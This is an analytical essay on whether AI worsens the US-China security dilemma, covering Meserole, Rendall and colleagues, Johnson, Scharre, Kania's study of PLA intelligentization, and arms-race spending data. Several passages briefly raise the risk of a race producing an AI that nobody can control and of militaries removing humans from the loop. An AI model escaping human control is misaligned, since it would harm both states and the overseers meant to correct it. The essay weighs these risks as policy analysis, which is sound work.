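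Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, applied the theory to AI in a short essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (2018). He argued that new military technology creates uncertainty about how it will be used and how powerful it will become. In the 1930s the major powers knew roughly what aircraft, radar and mechanized artillery could do, but not how an army would combine them until Germany overran Poland and France. Early in the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each worried that the other would build more powerful missiles. AI creates both kinds of uncertainty, and Meserole thought the mere prospect of a rival using it in an unexpected way was enough to make military planners' existing fears worse.

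Meserole also claimed that major advances in military technology have always compounded the security dilemma. This is too strong, since the machine gun favored defenders and should have made the dilemma milder. But on the traditional account of 1914, Europe's generals misjudged the machine gun, which fits his point about uncertainty.

Meserole's remedies aim to reduce uncertainty. Armed forces can use war games to think through unfamiliar tactics, and they can demonstrate new ones in public, as China's navy did when it tested more than 50 drones. But a demonstration also shows the rival a real threat, so it helps only if the rival had imagined something worse.

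Uncertainty about how powerful AI will become is harder to reduce, because companies develop most of it for civilian markets. Meserole considered three policies for the United States and China:

- **Full cooperation** would mean open trade in commercial AI and joint bodies to monitor its military uses. He thought the two countries distrusted each other too much for this.
- **Full competition** would mean strict export controls and separate supply chains. It would be enormously expensive, and each side would lose the information it gets from an open market.
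- **Partial cooperation** would restrict some technologies and set up channels for sharing information about them. Meserole called it the "least worst" option, and suggested fairly free trade in AI applications with strict controls on advanced hardware.

His preferred policy depends heavily on those channels. If governments adopt the export controls without the channels, they get some of the blindness he feared full competition would cause.

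Meserole argues that AI worsens the security dilemma mainly through uncertainty. Other writers have added more mechanisms, and the case is strongest when stated as five premises, none of which requires either government to be greedy.

### 1. Falling behind looks more costly

If a lead in AI can become a lead in everything else, AI increases the fear of exploitation that Jervis put at the center of the security dilemma.

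*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) presents the most ambitious version of this argument. It concerns artificial general intelligence, which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence, which would far surpass it. AI already helps engineers build better AI. If each generation sped up work on the next, one state might quickly gain a decisive advantage. Some analysts fear that state could then find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense. The rival would then lose its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as its second-strike capability. Rendall and colleagues think the mere possibility of such dominance could set off an intense security dilemma.

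The illustrative Stag Hunt payoffs show why. At their original values (CC 4, DC 3, DD 2, CD 1), a state will cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If the payoff for being left behind (CD) falls from 1 to −3, that threshold rises to 5/(5 + 1), or about 83 percent. A state that is 70 percent confident in its rival would have cooperated before, expecting 3.1 from cooperating and 2.7 from arming. Now it expects only 1.9 from cooperating, so it arms even though its opinion of the rival has not changed.

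The assumption behind the −3 is much less certain than the arithmetic. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and that others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

The danger of AI itself may also work in the opposite direction. If a race could end with both sides losing control of what they build, mutual arming is worse than it used to be. If its value falls from 2 to −2 while the value of being left behind stays at −3, the threshold drops back to 0.50, because a state that holds back and is betrayed ends up only slightly worse off than if both had armed.

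*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this trade-off with two states that can each race toward superintelligence or pause, and sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent. Its formulas imply that if the states are evenly matched and fairly sure superintelligence is possible, and the winner gets all the benefit, a mutual pause is stable only when a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the winner's benefit, the figure falls to about 0.8. The stability of a pause therefore depends heavily on both the winner's advantage over the loser and how much the two governments fear the technology.

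### 2. AI strength is hard to count

Taliaferro argued that material power shapes policy only through leaders' estimates of it. Those estimates are easier to make for ships than for software. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting," and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same programs and each conclude that it would win a war. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had broken into its networks.

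Overestimating a rival's strength can keep an arms build-up going. Suppose one side buys 10 units of arms, and each side then responds by buying 0.8 times what the other just bought (a reaction ratio of *r* = 0.8). Purchases shrink every round, and the total levels off at 50 units. If both sides instead plan against 1.5 times the rival's real strength, the effective ratio is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so every purchase is larger than the last. By the tenth purchase, the total is about 260 units and still rising.

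If only one side exaggerates, the build-up settles, but at 550 units instead of 50. If both sides exaggerate, the build-up fails to settle at *r* = 0.8 once each overestimates the other's strength by more than 25 percent. At *r* = 0.5, each would have to overestimate it by more than 100 percent.

The illustration assumes that governments overestimate their rivals' progress, but a government that cannot see that progress might just as easily underestimate it. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that states would find it easier to pause if they were less sure who was ahead, partly because earlier work on AI races found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can be dangerous.

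However, errors probably tend to overestimate the threat, because planners usually get more blame for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. Rendall and colleagues also think some Americans may be deliberately inflating the threat from China, and find that much of the lobbying about a race comes from the technology industry.

In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of ambiguity before artificial general intelligence arrives, and that faster development could therefore make the world more stable. A good deal depends on how much states can learn about each other's AI programs.

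### 3. The same software serves attack and defense

Johnson thinks AI weakens what Jervis called offense-defense differentiation, most clearly in computer networks, where he expects AI used for attack to remain hard to tell from AI used for defense.

He finds it similarly hard to tell civilian technology from military technology. A drone that delivers packages and one that delivers explosives can have very similar specifications. Software that learned to recognize cats in online videos could help an aircraft find militants. Jervis used mobility as a rough guide to whether a weapon is offensive, but that doesn't help classify a computer program. A program that finds ships in satellite images could warn a garrison of an invasion fleet or guide missiles to the ships of a state that had attacked nobody.

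This premise is weak because Jervis was comparing whole forces and postures. Fortress guns and tanks were both made of steel, but observers could still tell them apart. They can still count landing ships or estimate a drone's range, whatever software is on board. AI worsens the security dilemma more where software determines what the hardware is for. If a state can turn its patrol drones into an attacking force overnight with a software update, its neighbors lose the warning they would have had while it built new weapons.

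Warships and tactical aircraft could already serve either offense or defense, so adding AI to such weapons leaves their purpose about as ambiguous as before.

If AI makes offensive and defensive postures look alike, how bad that is depends on whether it also favors the attacker. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), a commentary from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, treated this as one of the most important open questions about the technology.

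### 4. Speed rewards moving first

Johnson argues that AI makes striking first more attractive, which would shift the offense-defense balance toward the attacker. Only a defense with similar speed and autonomy can stop a large swarm of autonomous drones, so each side has a reason to hand more decisions to machines. AI in early-warning systems could give leaders less time to decide whether an attack is real.

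Johnson connects this to nuclear weapons through a hypothetical attack in which a state uses AI to find its rival's missiles, destroys most of them with long-range conventional weapons, and relies on missile defenses to stop the rest. The Pentagon has worked on AI that looks for signs of a coming missile launch, and Johnson reports that China and Russia fear such tools despite American reassurances. A government that expects to lose its missiles in an attack has a reason to use them early. In a second article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Johnson adds that AI-enhanced conventional weapons could lead to unintended nuclear escalation because nuclear and conventional forces are so intermingled.

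Speed does not by itself create a first-strike advantage, because a faster air defense makes an attack less rewarding. Speed favors the side that strikes first only if the opening attack destroys or blinds the forces that would retaliate. The argument therefore depends on showing that AI makes those forces more vulnerable.

States' beliefs about AI could worsen the security dilemma even if those beliefs lack evidence. Johnson quotes two RAND researchers, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who warned that AI for hunting missile launchers might be destabilizing because it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty." Rendall and colleagues likewise think that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

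### 5. Fear of losing puts untested systems into service

In *Killer Apps*, Paul Scharre (2019), also of the Center for a New American Security, argued that the real danger for each country was that belief in a race would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems, and that governments were worrying about the wrong thing. In Jervis's terms, this argument concerns how vulnerable states feel. It also draws on Taliaferro's point about domestic politics, because fear can change which weapons an army fields only if the institutions that test them give way.

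Scharre begins with the unreliability of AI. Researchers had built a plastic turtle that one image recognition system classified as a rifle, and an enemy would look for such weaknesses. Testing helps, but it often takes even more time and money than testing ordinary military hardware, which can also fail unexpectedly. When F-22 fighters first crossed the International Date Line, their computers crashed. Scharre then imagines an AI tool that can break into enemy networks unnoticed. The first government to deploy such a tool would gain a great advantage, so a government that suspects its rival of building one may cut testing short.

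Johnson made the same prediction in 2019, and recent American policy gives it some support. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, wrote in the January 2026 strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment here means how well an AI system does what its makers intend. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and wanted the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth, in a January speech, described a team with authority to waive requirements not set by law.

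Hegseth justified this by describing military AI as a race, which is close to what Scharre feared. But a strategy shows only what officials intend. Showing that the armed forces cut testing short would require records of what they tested and fielded. Hegseth also blamed old bureaucratic habits, which he might have attacked even without a foreign rival. The policy fits less well with Johnson's expectation that liberal-democratic norms would hold the United States back more than China, although Johnson did warn that American commitments to human control might waver.

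Scharre's argument is in tension with the claim that falling behind would be a disaster. If hurried AI systems are unreliable, a rival that rushes them into service may be weaker than it looks, and other governments have less reason to copy it. The two claims are compatible only if governments overrate their rivals' AI, or if the AI works well enough to win battles but fails often enough to cause accidents. Scharre takes roughly the first view. His later paper *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) rejects the term "arms race" for military AI but repeats his warning about testing.

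Rendall and colleagues apply the same reasoning to superintelligence. They argue that a state that races faces a "triple risk" because it may be overtaken, provoke a war, or help create an AI that nobody can control. The last would hurt the winner as much as the loser. They do not think China is racing to superintelligence yet, but they warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

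Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share what they learn about keeping AI under control, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. This advice makes sense even between enemies, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing probably would not reveal much about a state's intentions, though, as they hope it would, because a greedy state would also want its rival's AI to stay under control and could share too.

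### Which steps are logic and which need evidence

Most of the premises combine an if-then claim that follows from Jervis's or Taliaferro's theory with a factual claim that the theory cannot establish.

| Premise | What follows from the theory | What still needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Falling behind looks more costly | If being left behind gets worse and nothing else changes, cooperation takes more trust. | Leaders expect a lead in AI to be decisive, and fear that more than they fear the race itself. |
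| AI strength is hard to count | If both sides overestimate each other by enough, a build-up that would have settled keeps growing. | Governments cannot see each other's AI clearly, and their errors run high. |
| The same software serves attack and defense | If postures look alike, peaceful states lose warning and a way to recognize each other. | AI blurs whole forces that observers could previously tell apart. |
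| Speed rewards moving first | If the first blow disarms the victim, a frightened state has a reason to strike. | AI makes retaliatory forces more vulnerable, or leaders believe it does. |
| Fear puts untested systems into service | Very little. Fear is a reason to hurry, but also a reason to want weapons that work. | Governments cut testing because of their rivals, and the resulting failures endanger both sides. |

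The illustrations use invented values (−3 and 1.5), so they show how the dilemma could get worse but not how likely that is. The case does not need all five premises. A large enough increase in the harm from falling behind could make two peaceful states arm, even if they could count each other's AI perfectly and test every system for years.

According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), arms-race dynamics in AI are likely to intensify, but whether they make war between great powers more likely is "genuinely open." The answer depends partly on whether the two sides are racing or just modernizing their forces as they would have anyway. Even a real race might end in stable deterrence, and current evidence may suggest that defenders have the advantage. An increase in the risk of war is therefore plausible but possibly modest, and a good deal smaller than most warnings about an AI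 arms race imply.

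## What Kania argued in 2018 about Chinese military AI

A spiral needs two sides that react to each other, and Hegseth's strategy shows only the American side. To describe the Chinese side, Elsa Kania, an American analyst at the Center for a New American Security who reads Chinese, studied what officers and scholars of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, were writing about AI. If they wanted AI because they feared American AI, that would be evidence of a spiral, but if they would have wanted it anyway, it would look more like ordinary modernization.

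Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, surveyed Chinese military journals, government plans, patents and press reports. She followed it with several shorter texts in 2018. Her April commentary for Defense One, *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*, objects to the popular phrase "arms race" and never mentions the security dilemma. Kania (2018), in *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation*, described China's progress in AI and quantum technology that May. Of the 2018 texts, only her October essay for the Hoover Institution, *The AI Titans' Security Dilemmas*, refers to Jervis. In December she published a chapter on AI in Chinese military command, and Erickson (2021), in *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf*, reprints its abstract. The current text of the Hoover essay refers to events of early 2019, so it may not show exactly what she argued in 2018.

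### From informatized to intelligentized warfare

Chinese planners divide military modernization into three kinds of work. Mechanization means buying modern ships, aircraft and tanks, and informatization means linking them through networks. Intelligentization, a clumsy translation of 智能化, means building AI and other new technologies into the whole force, as Stokes (2024) explained to a US congressional commission.

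Kania found that PLA officers expected AI to solve a problem that informatization had created. Networked sensors gave commanders more data than their staffs could process. AI could sort this data at machine speed and help commanders understand a battle sooner. The officers expected AI to become as basic to war as information technology already was, and they called the result "intelligentized" warfare.

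The PLA had fallen behind during the earlier revolution in information technology, and its officers feared another "generational gap" with the US military, which they treated as their most powerful potential enemy. Some worried about a "technological surprise attack." These fears are close to what Jervis meant by felt vulnerability.

China's leaders gave the idea official backing in 2017. In July the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and build an AI industry worth a trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. Most of the plan concerned the civilian economy, but it also called for AI in command decisions, war-gaming and military equipment. In October Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA should speed up intelligentization.

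Kania identified a variety of Chinese military AI projects. A naval research fund paid for software that finds ships in satellite images. Another military office supported machine learning for underwater sound. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew swarms of 67, then 119, then 200 fixed-wing drones. Kania warned in her Hoover Institution essay that observers could not tell by watching such swarms how autonomous they were, and that most of these capabilities were still in research or testing.

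In 2017, Kania found no formal PLA strategy for AI and no agreed theory of how to fight with it. In a 2021 journal article, she wrote that PLA authors used "intelligentization" in varying and sometimes inconsistent ways. The term is therefore rather poor evidence of what any particular unit was building, though it is good evidence of enthusiasm.

### Lessons from a board game and a Pentagon strategy

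In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the Chinese game of go. Kania (2017) noted that computers had mastered go at least a decade earlier than expected. PLA thinkers held seminars on the match, and one commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The PLA's Joint Staff Department thought the result showed AI's "tremendous potential" in command and war-gaming.

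Kania suggested that the match was China's "Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. In her account, it helped persuade Chinese leaders to write the 2017 plan. They took the match and the AI strategies that the Obama administration published in 2016 as signs that the United States was moving ahead.

AlphaGo was an odd cause for military alarm because it was neither a weapon nor a government project. The alarm makes more sense if AI strength is hard to measure, since a government that cannot inspect its rival's military software has to judge from whatever it can see. But go is a poor guide to war because both players see the whole board, the rules stay fixed, and a program can practice against itself any number of times. PLA researchers recognized some of these differences. Kania reports that they worried about the fog of war and thought the "art of command"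 was still beyond machines.

The other American influence, a deliberate one, was the Third Offset strategy, which the Pentagon began in the mid-2010s to regain a military advantage through learning machines, human-machine teams, and autonomous weapons. The name refers to two earlier attempts to offset a rival's strengths, first with nuclear weapons and later with stealth aircraft and precision strikes.

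Kania's Hoover essay and her 2017 report together describe something like a spiral:

1. From the 1990s the PLA developed "trump card" weapons aimed at weak points in American forces.
2. The Pentagon grew worried about Chinese and Russian capabilities, including weapons that could keep its forces at a distance, and launched the Third Offset.
3. PLA strategists studied the Third Offset closely, and Kania concluded that it had intensified China's own efforts.
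4. American concern about Chinese AI then fed calls for a national AI strategy in the United States.

This is the best evidence in her work that each side was responding to the other, but it does not show that fear was the motive, because offensive realists would expect much the same sequence.

Some of the Chinese response was also imitation. PLA researchers studied Deep Green, an American project from the mid-2000s that was supposed to predict how a battle might develop and offer commanders a choice of plans. The US government had stopped funding the project, so the PLA probably copied it more in search of good ideas than in reaction to a threat.

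A 2018 white paper on AI security from a Chinese think tank gave Kania a better example of the psychology Jervis described. The white paper warned of "a new round of arms race" and pointed to American and Russian efforts, but it left out the PLA's own, as she observed in a February 2019 comment that Erickson reproduces. Dean Acheson had shown a similar blind spot about NATO. The think tank may have left out the PLA's programs out of caution rather than blindness, since they are a sensitive subject for a think tank in Beijing.

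### Overtaking on the bend

PLA officers wanted to overtake rivals as well as catch up with them. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission under China's top military body, used a driving expression that means overtaking on a bend. He hoped that a change in the form of war would let China pass a rival it could not otherwise catch, and he warned that armies that failed to disrupt others would be disrupted themselves.

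The hope has some basis, because an army with less invested in the old way of fighting has less to give up. When a Chinese company displayed a stealth drone called the CH-7 in 2018, observers speculated that China's navy might become the first to fly unmanned aircraft from carriers. Kania wrote for the Hoover Institution that inexperience might help, because the navy had little tradition of piloted carrier aviation to protect. She also saw a display in Beijing's Military Museum of a drone swarm attacking an aircraft carrier.

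A state may want superiority because it feels weak and threatened or because it plans to expand, so a wish to overtake the United States does not show whether China is greedy. For example, a drone swarm that could drive American carriers away from China's coast would protect Chinese cities but also make an invasion of Taiwan easier. Kania wrote in May 2018 that the PLA also hoped to gain a decisive advantage over its regional rivals, which was unlikely to reassure them.

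### The battlefield singularity

The title of Kania's 2017 report comes from an idea in Chinese military writing. Some PLA thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human minds and commanders can no longer take part in each decision.

Military writers distinguish between three levels of human control. A person "in the loop" makes or at least approves each decision. A person "on the loop" supervises the machine and can step in. When people are "out of the loop," the machine acts without them. Some PLA authors thought that armies would have to move gradually from keeping people in the loop toward leaving them out of it.

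If each army expects the other to remove its people from the loop, each has a reason to do so first, even if both would prefer to keep them there. Kania raised a version of this worry, writing that the US military might face pressure to adapt if China or Russia pursued full autonomy without similar constraints. In such a spiral, both sides could give up more and more human control without buying more weapons.

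But Kania said the singularity was speculation by individual authors. She thought the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon. General Liu considered a mixture of human and machine intelligence the highest form of intelligence. PLA commanders also liked to centralize decisions. In what the Chinese call "skip-echelon command," senior officers used modern communications to bypass the chain of command and direct small units themselves. Kania thought commanders who distrusted their subordinates might prefer a machine, or might be just as unwilling to trust one.

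The Communist Party had its own reasons to hesitate over military AI. The Chinese company Tencent had recently shut down two chatbots after they produced criticism of the Party, one of several signs that an AI system's output might not be what its owners wanted. The PLA is the Party's army, and Kania expected problems if anyone came to see AI as a challenge to the Party's authority.

By December 2018 Kania's view had become a little more specific. In the chapter abstract that Erickson reprints, she wrote that the PLA might make a "pragmatic decision" to take humans out of the loop in certain settings where speed was most valuable. She added that the PLA also recognized the benefits of combining people and machines.

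### Why she disliked "arms race"

In March 2017, Kania published an article titled "The Next U.S.-China Arms Race: Artificial Intelligence?" A year later, she wrote in Defense One that the phrase "arms race" was too simplistic. By January 2020, she was "absolutely exhausted" by it, she told Gady (2020) in *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition*.

Her main objection was that AI is not a weapon. It is a name for many techniques, and their military uses include maintenance and logistics. The most important effects might have little to do with weapons. For example, automation could put people out of work and increase inequality, which Kania thought might ultimately be highly destabilizing.

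Kania also pointed to cooperation between the United States and China. Private companies did most of the work on AI and published much of it openly. In 2018 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began partnerships with the Chinese AI companies iFlytek and SenseTime. Kania thought such exchanges could benefit both countries, although some needed scrutiny because China wanted to use civilian research for military purposes. In a comment that July, she wrote that leadership in AI would not be a "zero-sum game," meaning that one country could gain without the other losing.

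These are good reasons to avoid the phrase, but they do little to rule out a security dilemma. Jervis's argument covers any means a state uses to protect itself. Railroads are not weapons either, but before 1914 they were the source of much of the fear about who would mobilize first. Kania never denied that the two militaries were competing, and in the same Defense One commentary she wrote that "the risks of rapid advances and military competition" were real.

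Kania also based part of her argument on the state of the technology. She described the AI systems of 2018 as brittle, meaning that they failed easily in unfamiliar conditions and that an enemy could fool them. She thought fully autonomous weapons, "or even cars," were hardly imminent. That judgment is now dated, since driverless taxis carry passengers in American and Chinese cities and AI can do much that it could not do then.

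Kania thought that the limits of AI, including its brittleness, might cause more trouble in the near term than its power. Even a system that only analyzes intelligence can misclassify an image, and the error can reach a leader during a crisis. She therefore proposed that the United States, China and Russia discuss testing standards and fail-safes, an approach she later developed with Andrew Imbrie.

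### What held the PLA back

Kania gave Chinese weaknesses nearly as much attention as Chinese ambitions, though readers in Washington may have remembered the ambitions better.

China's most obvious shortage was of AI specialists. In early 2017, according to LinkedIn figures that Kania cites, the United States had 850,000 people in AI jobs and China had 50,000. The true gap was probably smaller, since LinkedIn must have missed many Chinese engineers, but the Chinese government admitted a severe shortage in its own AI plan. The PLA also had to compete with technology companies for the available specialists. It responded by creating new academic programs and offering civilian scientists better terms.

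Data was a less obvious problem. Military AI needs a different kind of data from civilian AI, since a program cannot learn how an American carrier group maneuvers from photographs of shoppers in Shanghai. PLA researchers themselves noted that they lacked operational data, which was hard to collect on their own forces and harder to collect on an expected opponent. Many people nonetheless counted China's overall share of the world's data, which forecasters expected to reach 20 percent by 2020 and 30 percent by 2030, as a decisive advantage.

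The PLA had also not fought a war since 1979, when it invaded Vietnam. It hoped to make up for this with simulations and AI-assisted war games. These may well help, but somebody has to decide how the simulated enemy behaves, and an army without recent combat experience may guess wrong.

China also had to get technology from companies into military units, which it tried to do through a policy called military-civil fusion. Kania found examples of this, including a joint laboratory for command technology that the search company Baidu set up with a military electronics institute. But the PLA had traditionally preferred to buy from state-owned defense firms, and private companies often struggled to meet its standards. General Liu complained about duplication. Kania thought the policy might become an important advantage if it worked, but in 2018 she still described its history as one of "mixed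 success."

For a rival trying to judge Chinese strength, these obstacles suggest that PLA publications made the force look more advanced than it was. The obstacles did not necessarily weaken China's interest in AI, because an army short of skilled officers and combat experience has more to gain from machines that might make up for the lack. Kania also saw this and thought the PLA might adopt some unmanned systems faster because of its weaknesses. She doubted, however, that it had recognized how many new human problems automation can create.

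### What became of her expectations

Kania's expectation that intelligentization might become a guiding principle for the PLA has held up well. In 2020 China set a goal of speeding up mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together by 2027. Stokes interprets this as an attempt to make progress on all three at once. This differs slightly from the writings Kania studied, in which AI came as a later stage. It also means that China's planners did not think mechanization and informatization were finished.

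China has since acquired the modern ships, tanks and aircraft it once lacked, and data links connect many of them. In recent years the PLA has also published thousands of procurement requests, which are a better guide to its AI plans than essays by individual officers. But a request shows only what a unit wanted to buy, not whether the product worked, whether the unit had the data to train it, or whether a commander would trust it in battle.

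Bartley (2025) notes in *China's AI Development Trajectory* that Western observers quickly grouped China's national AI plan with the country's industrial strategy and military-civil fusion. He describes a path from "fragmented authoritarianism," in which competing agencies and local governments shape policy, to "securitisation," in which leaders treat a subject as a matter of national security. If he is right, Westerners who saw a single strategic design in 2017 overestimated how unified China was at the time. Kania had reported some of this fragmentation, noting that at least fifteen government bodies had a part in the plan and that cities and provinces were writing their own.

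Her larger forecast, that China might equal or overtake the United States in military AI, is harder to check. When Gady asked her in 2020 who was ahead, she said the US military still appeared to be, but that it was far too soon to be sure. She doubted there was a single answer, since one country might lead in cyber operations and another in autonomous missiles.

### How far Kania supports the claim

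Kania cautiously supports the claim that AI intensifies the security dilemma. In the Hoover Institution essay, she writes that advances in AI "could exacerbate current security dilemmas among great powers" because AI often improves the quality of a rival's forces in ways that outsiders cannot easily see. Uncertainty about the military balance may then lead each side to overestimate the other and invest more. She also fears that competition might lead to compromises on safety.

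This is mostly the argument that AI strength is hard to count. Meserole made a similar argument in November 2018, without Kania's evidence from Chinese sources. Neither measured how far governments misjudge each other's AI, and Kania's experience suggests that the errors go both ways. She told Gady that she began her research because she thought Americans were underestimating China. Later she also worried about fatalism and a tendency to overestimate China.

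Kania mentions Jervis only in a footnote to the Hoover essay, for his classic work on the security dilemma. She does not ask whether AI favors attack or defense, or whether it makes offensive and defensive postures harder to tell apart, both of which Johnson took up in 2019. Unlike Rendall and colleagues, she does not rely on the idea that superintelligence might give one state a permanent advantage. She thought competition was more likely to destabilize relations between nuclear powers than to produce superintelligence.

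Kania also allowed that AI might have the opposite effect, because better early warning could make China more confident that it could respond to a nuclear attack, and so less nervous. In *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* (2019), she examined AI in Chinese nuclear command and found reasons for both hope and concern.

In 2019 essays that Erickson excerpts, Kania argued that the security dilemma between the United States and China began well before it drew recent attention, and she did not think AI had started it. Part of the dilemma was unrelated to weapons. American governments had long promoted "engagement," meaning trade and contact that they hoped would change China, and they considered this policy friendly. China's leaders saw it as a Trojan horse that threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. Kania called this a "regime security dilemma." An agreement limiting military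 AI would do little to reduce that fear.

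## The case that there is no AI arms spiral between the United States and China

Kania disliked the phrase "arms race" mostly because AI is not a weapon. Scharre, her colleague at the Center for a New American Security, accepted in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that the two countries were competing over military AI, but denied that they were spending on it the way states do in an arms race. Skeptics like Scharre still think the competition is dangerous, but they doubt that each side's purchases are driving up the other's.

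### What counts as an arms race

Like Johnson, Scharre compares AI to electricity. Countries that adopt such technologies early grow richer, and wealth makes them stronger. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, more than doubled their output per person, while Russia's grew by only 7 percent. This history gives governments a reason to want AI throughout their economies, regardless of what weapons other countries are buying.

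*Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) asked what the United States and China were supposed to be racing toward. Machine learning does everything from recognizing objects to composing symphonies, so it is hard to say what winning would mean. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend not to class AI competition as a whole as an arms race, mainly because AI has so many uses.

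This argument is limited by itself because, as Hatz notes, scholars also accept that a general AI race could include an arms race in military AI.

Scharre therefore needs a test that looks at military spending. He takes one from Michael Wallace, a political scientist who in 1979 set four conditions for an arms race:

- Two or more states increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time.
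- Military competition causes the increase, rather than domestic forces unrelated to the rivalry.
- The states' foreign and defense policies depend heavily on each other.
- Their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. At 5 percent a budget doubles in about 14 years, and at 20 percent in less than four.

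Scharre says the United States and China arguably meet the last two conditions, but thinks they don't meet the one on spending. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

Scharre's 0.7 percent figure is the share of military spending that went to one technology in one year, whereas the thresholds Wallace proposed apply to the growth of a state's whole military budget. A program can grow tenfold and still be too small to affect the total. Software is also cheap compared with the ships and aircraft that use it, so a military could change a great deal without spending much on AI.

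### Spending in 2026

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in fiscal 2026, the first year it gave them their own budget line, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). About $12 billion of this was for uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles, some of which people steer remotely, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*.

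In its next request, in April 2026, the Pentagon asked to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare office from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The whole defense request came to $1.5 trillion, 42 percent more than the current year's budget. If Congress approved it, American spending would easily exceed Wallace's threshold.

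Congress probably will not pass $350 billion of the Department of War's budget request, including $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy." The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) put this money outside the regular annual budget and relied on Congress to pass it through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. After the November midterm elections, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, thought a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, also said it was "not going to happen," according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

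The Senate's regular spending bill would provide less. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare office.

| Budget | What the figure covers | Amount | Share of the budget or bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020 | AI research and development (estimate) | $5 billion | 0.7% |
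| Fiscal 2026 request | AI and autonomy, mostly vehicles | $13.4 billion | 1.3% |
| Fiscal 2027 request | Autonomous warfare office | $54.6 billion | 3.6% |
| Fiscal 2027 Senate bill | Drones and counter-drone systems | $6.2 billion | 0.6% |

These categories differ too much to give a reliable growth rate for military AI, but the total budget is easier to compare. The $1.5 trillion request is 42 percent above the current budget, which is therefore about $1.06 trillion. Without the $350 billion, the request would be $1.15 trillion, a rise of about 9 percent before inflation. Regular spending would rise faster than that, because the current budget includes some one-time money. However, McDougall reports that the presumed next chair of the House committee is talking about a cap of $1 trillion, which would put the total below the current budget.

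China's official defense budget grew by 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but short of an arms race. Its last double-digit increase was in 2015, two years before the national AI plan. China doesn't publish its total spending on military AI. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated from contracts awarded in 2020 that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on military AI, but that estimate is old and probably misses secret programs.

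So Scharre's conclusion still holds, though it would be in doubt if Congress had approved the full American request and China had matched it. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said AI made up roughly 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget and called the contest an "adoption competition" over which military can make better use of the technology.

Total spending could also stay flat while AI's share of it rises. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials said they would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone funding if the $350 billion was not approved. A rival might find the resulting force more alarming than the old one, even though it cost no more.

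### A security dilemma without a race

Scharre thinks the broader term "security dilemma" describes the situation much better than "arms race." In one of his examples, fear of French work on poison gas helped push Germany to develop chemical weapons in the First World War. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much.

Like Kania, he worries that armies will remove people from decision-making in order to keep up with each other. He compares this to a biological arms race, in which predators and prey both get faster and neither gains on the other.

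Wallace's test would not detect such a contest. The skeptics' strongest evidence is about money, so it does little to rule out the kind of spiral Scharre himself fears.

### Three explanations

The figures also cannot tell us why each country buys what it does. There are at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | What should decide the timing | What officials should say |
|---|---|---|
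| Each country reacts to the other | One country's move soon follows the other's | They name the rival |
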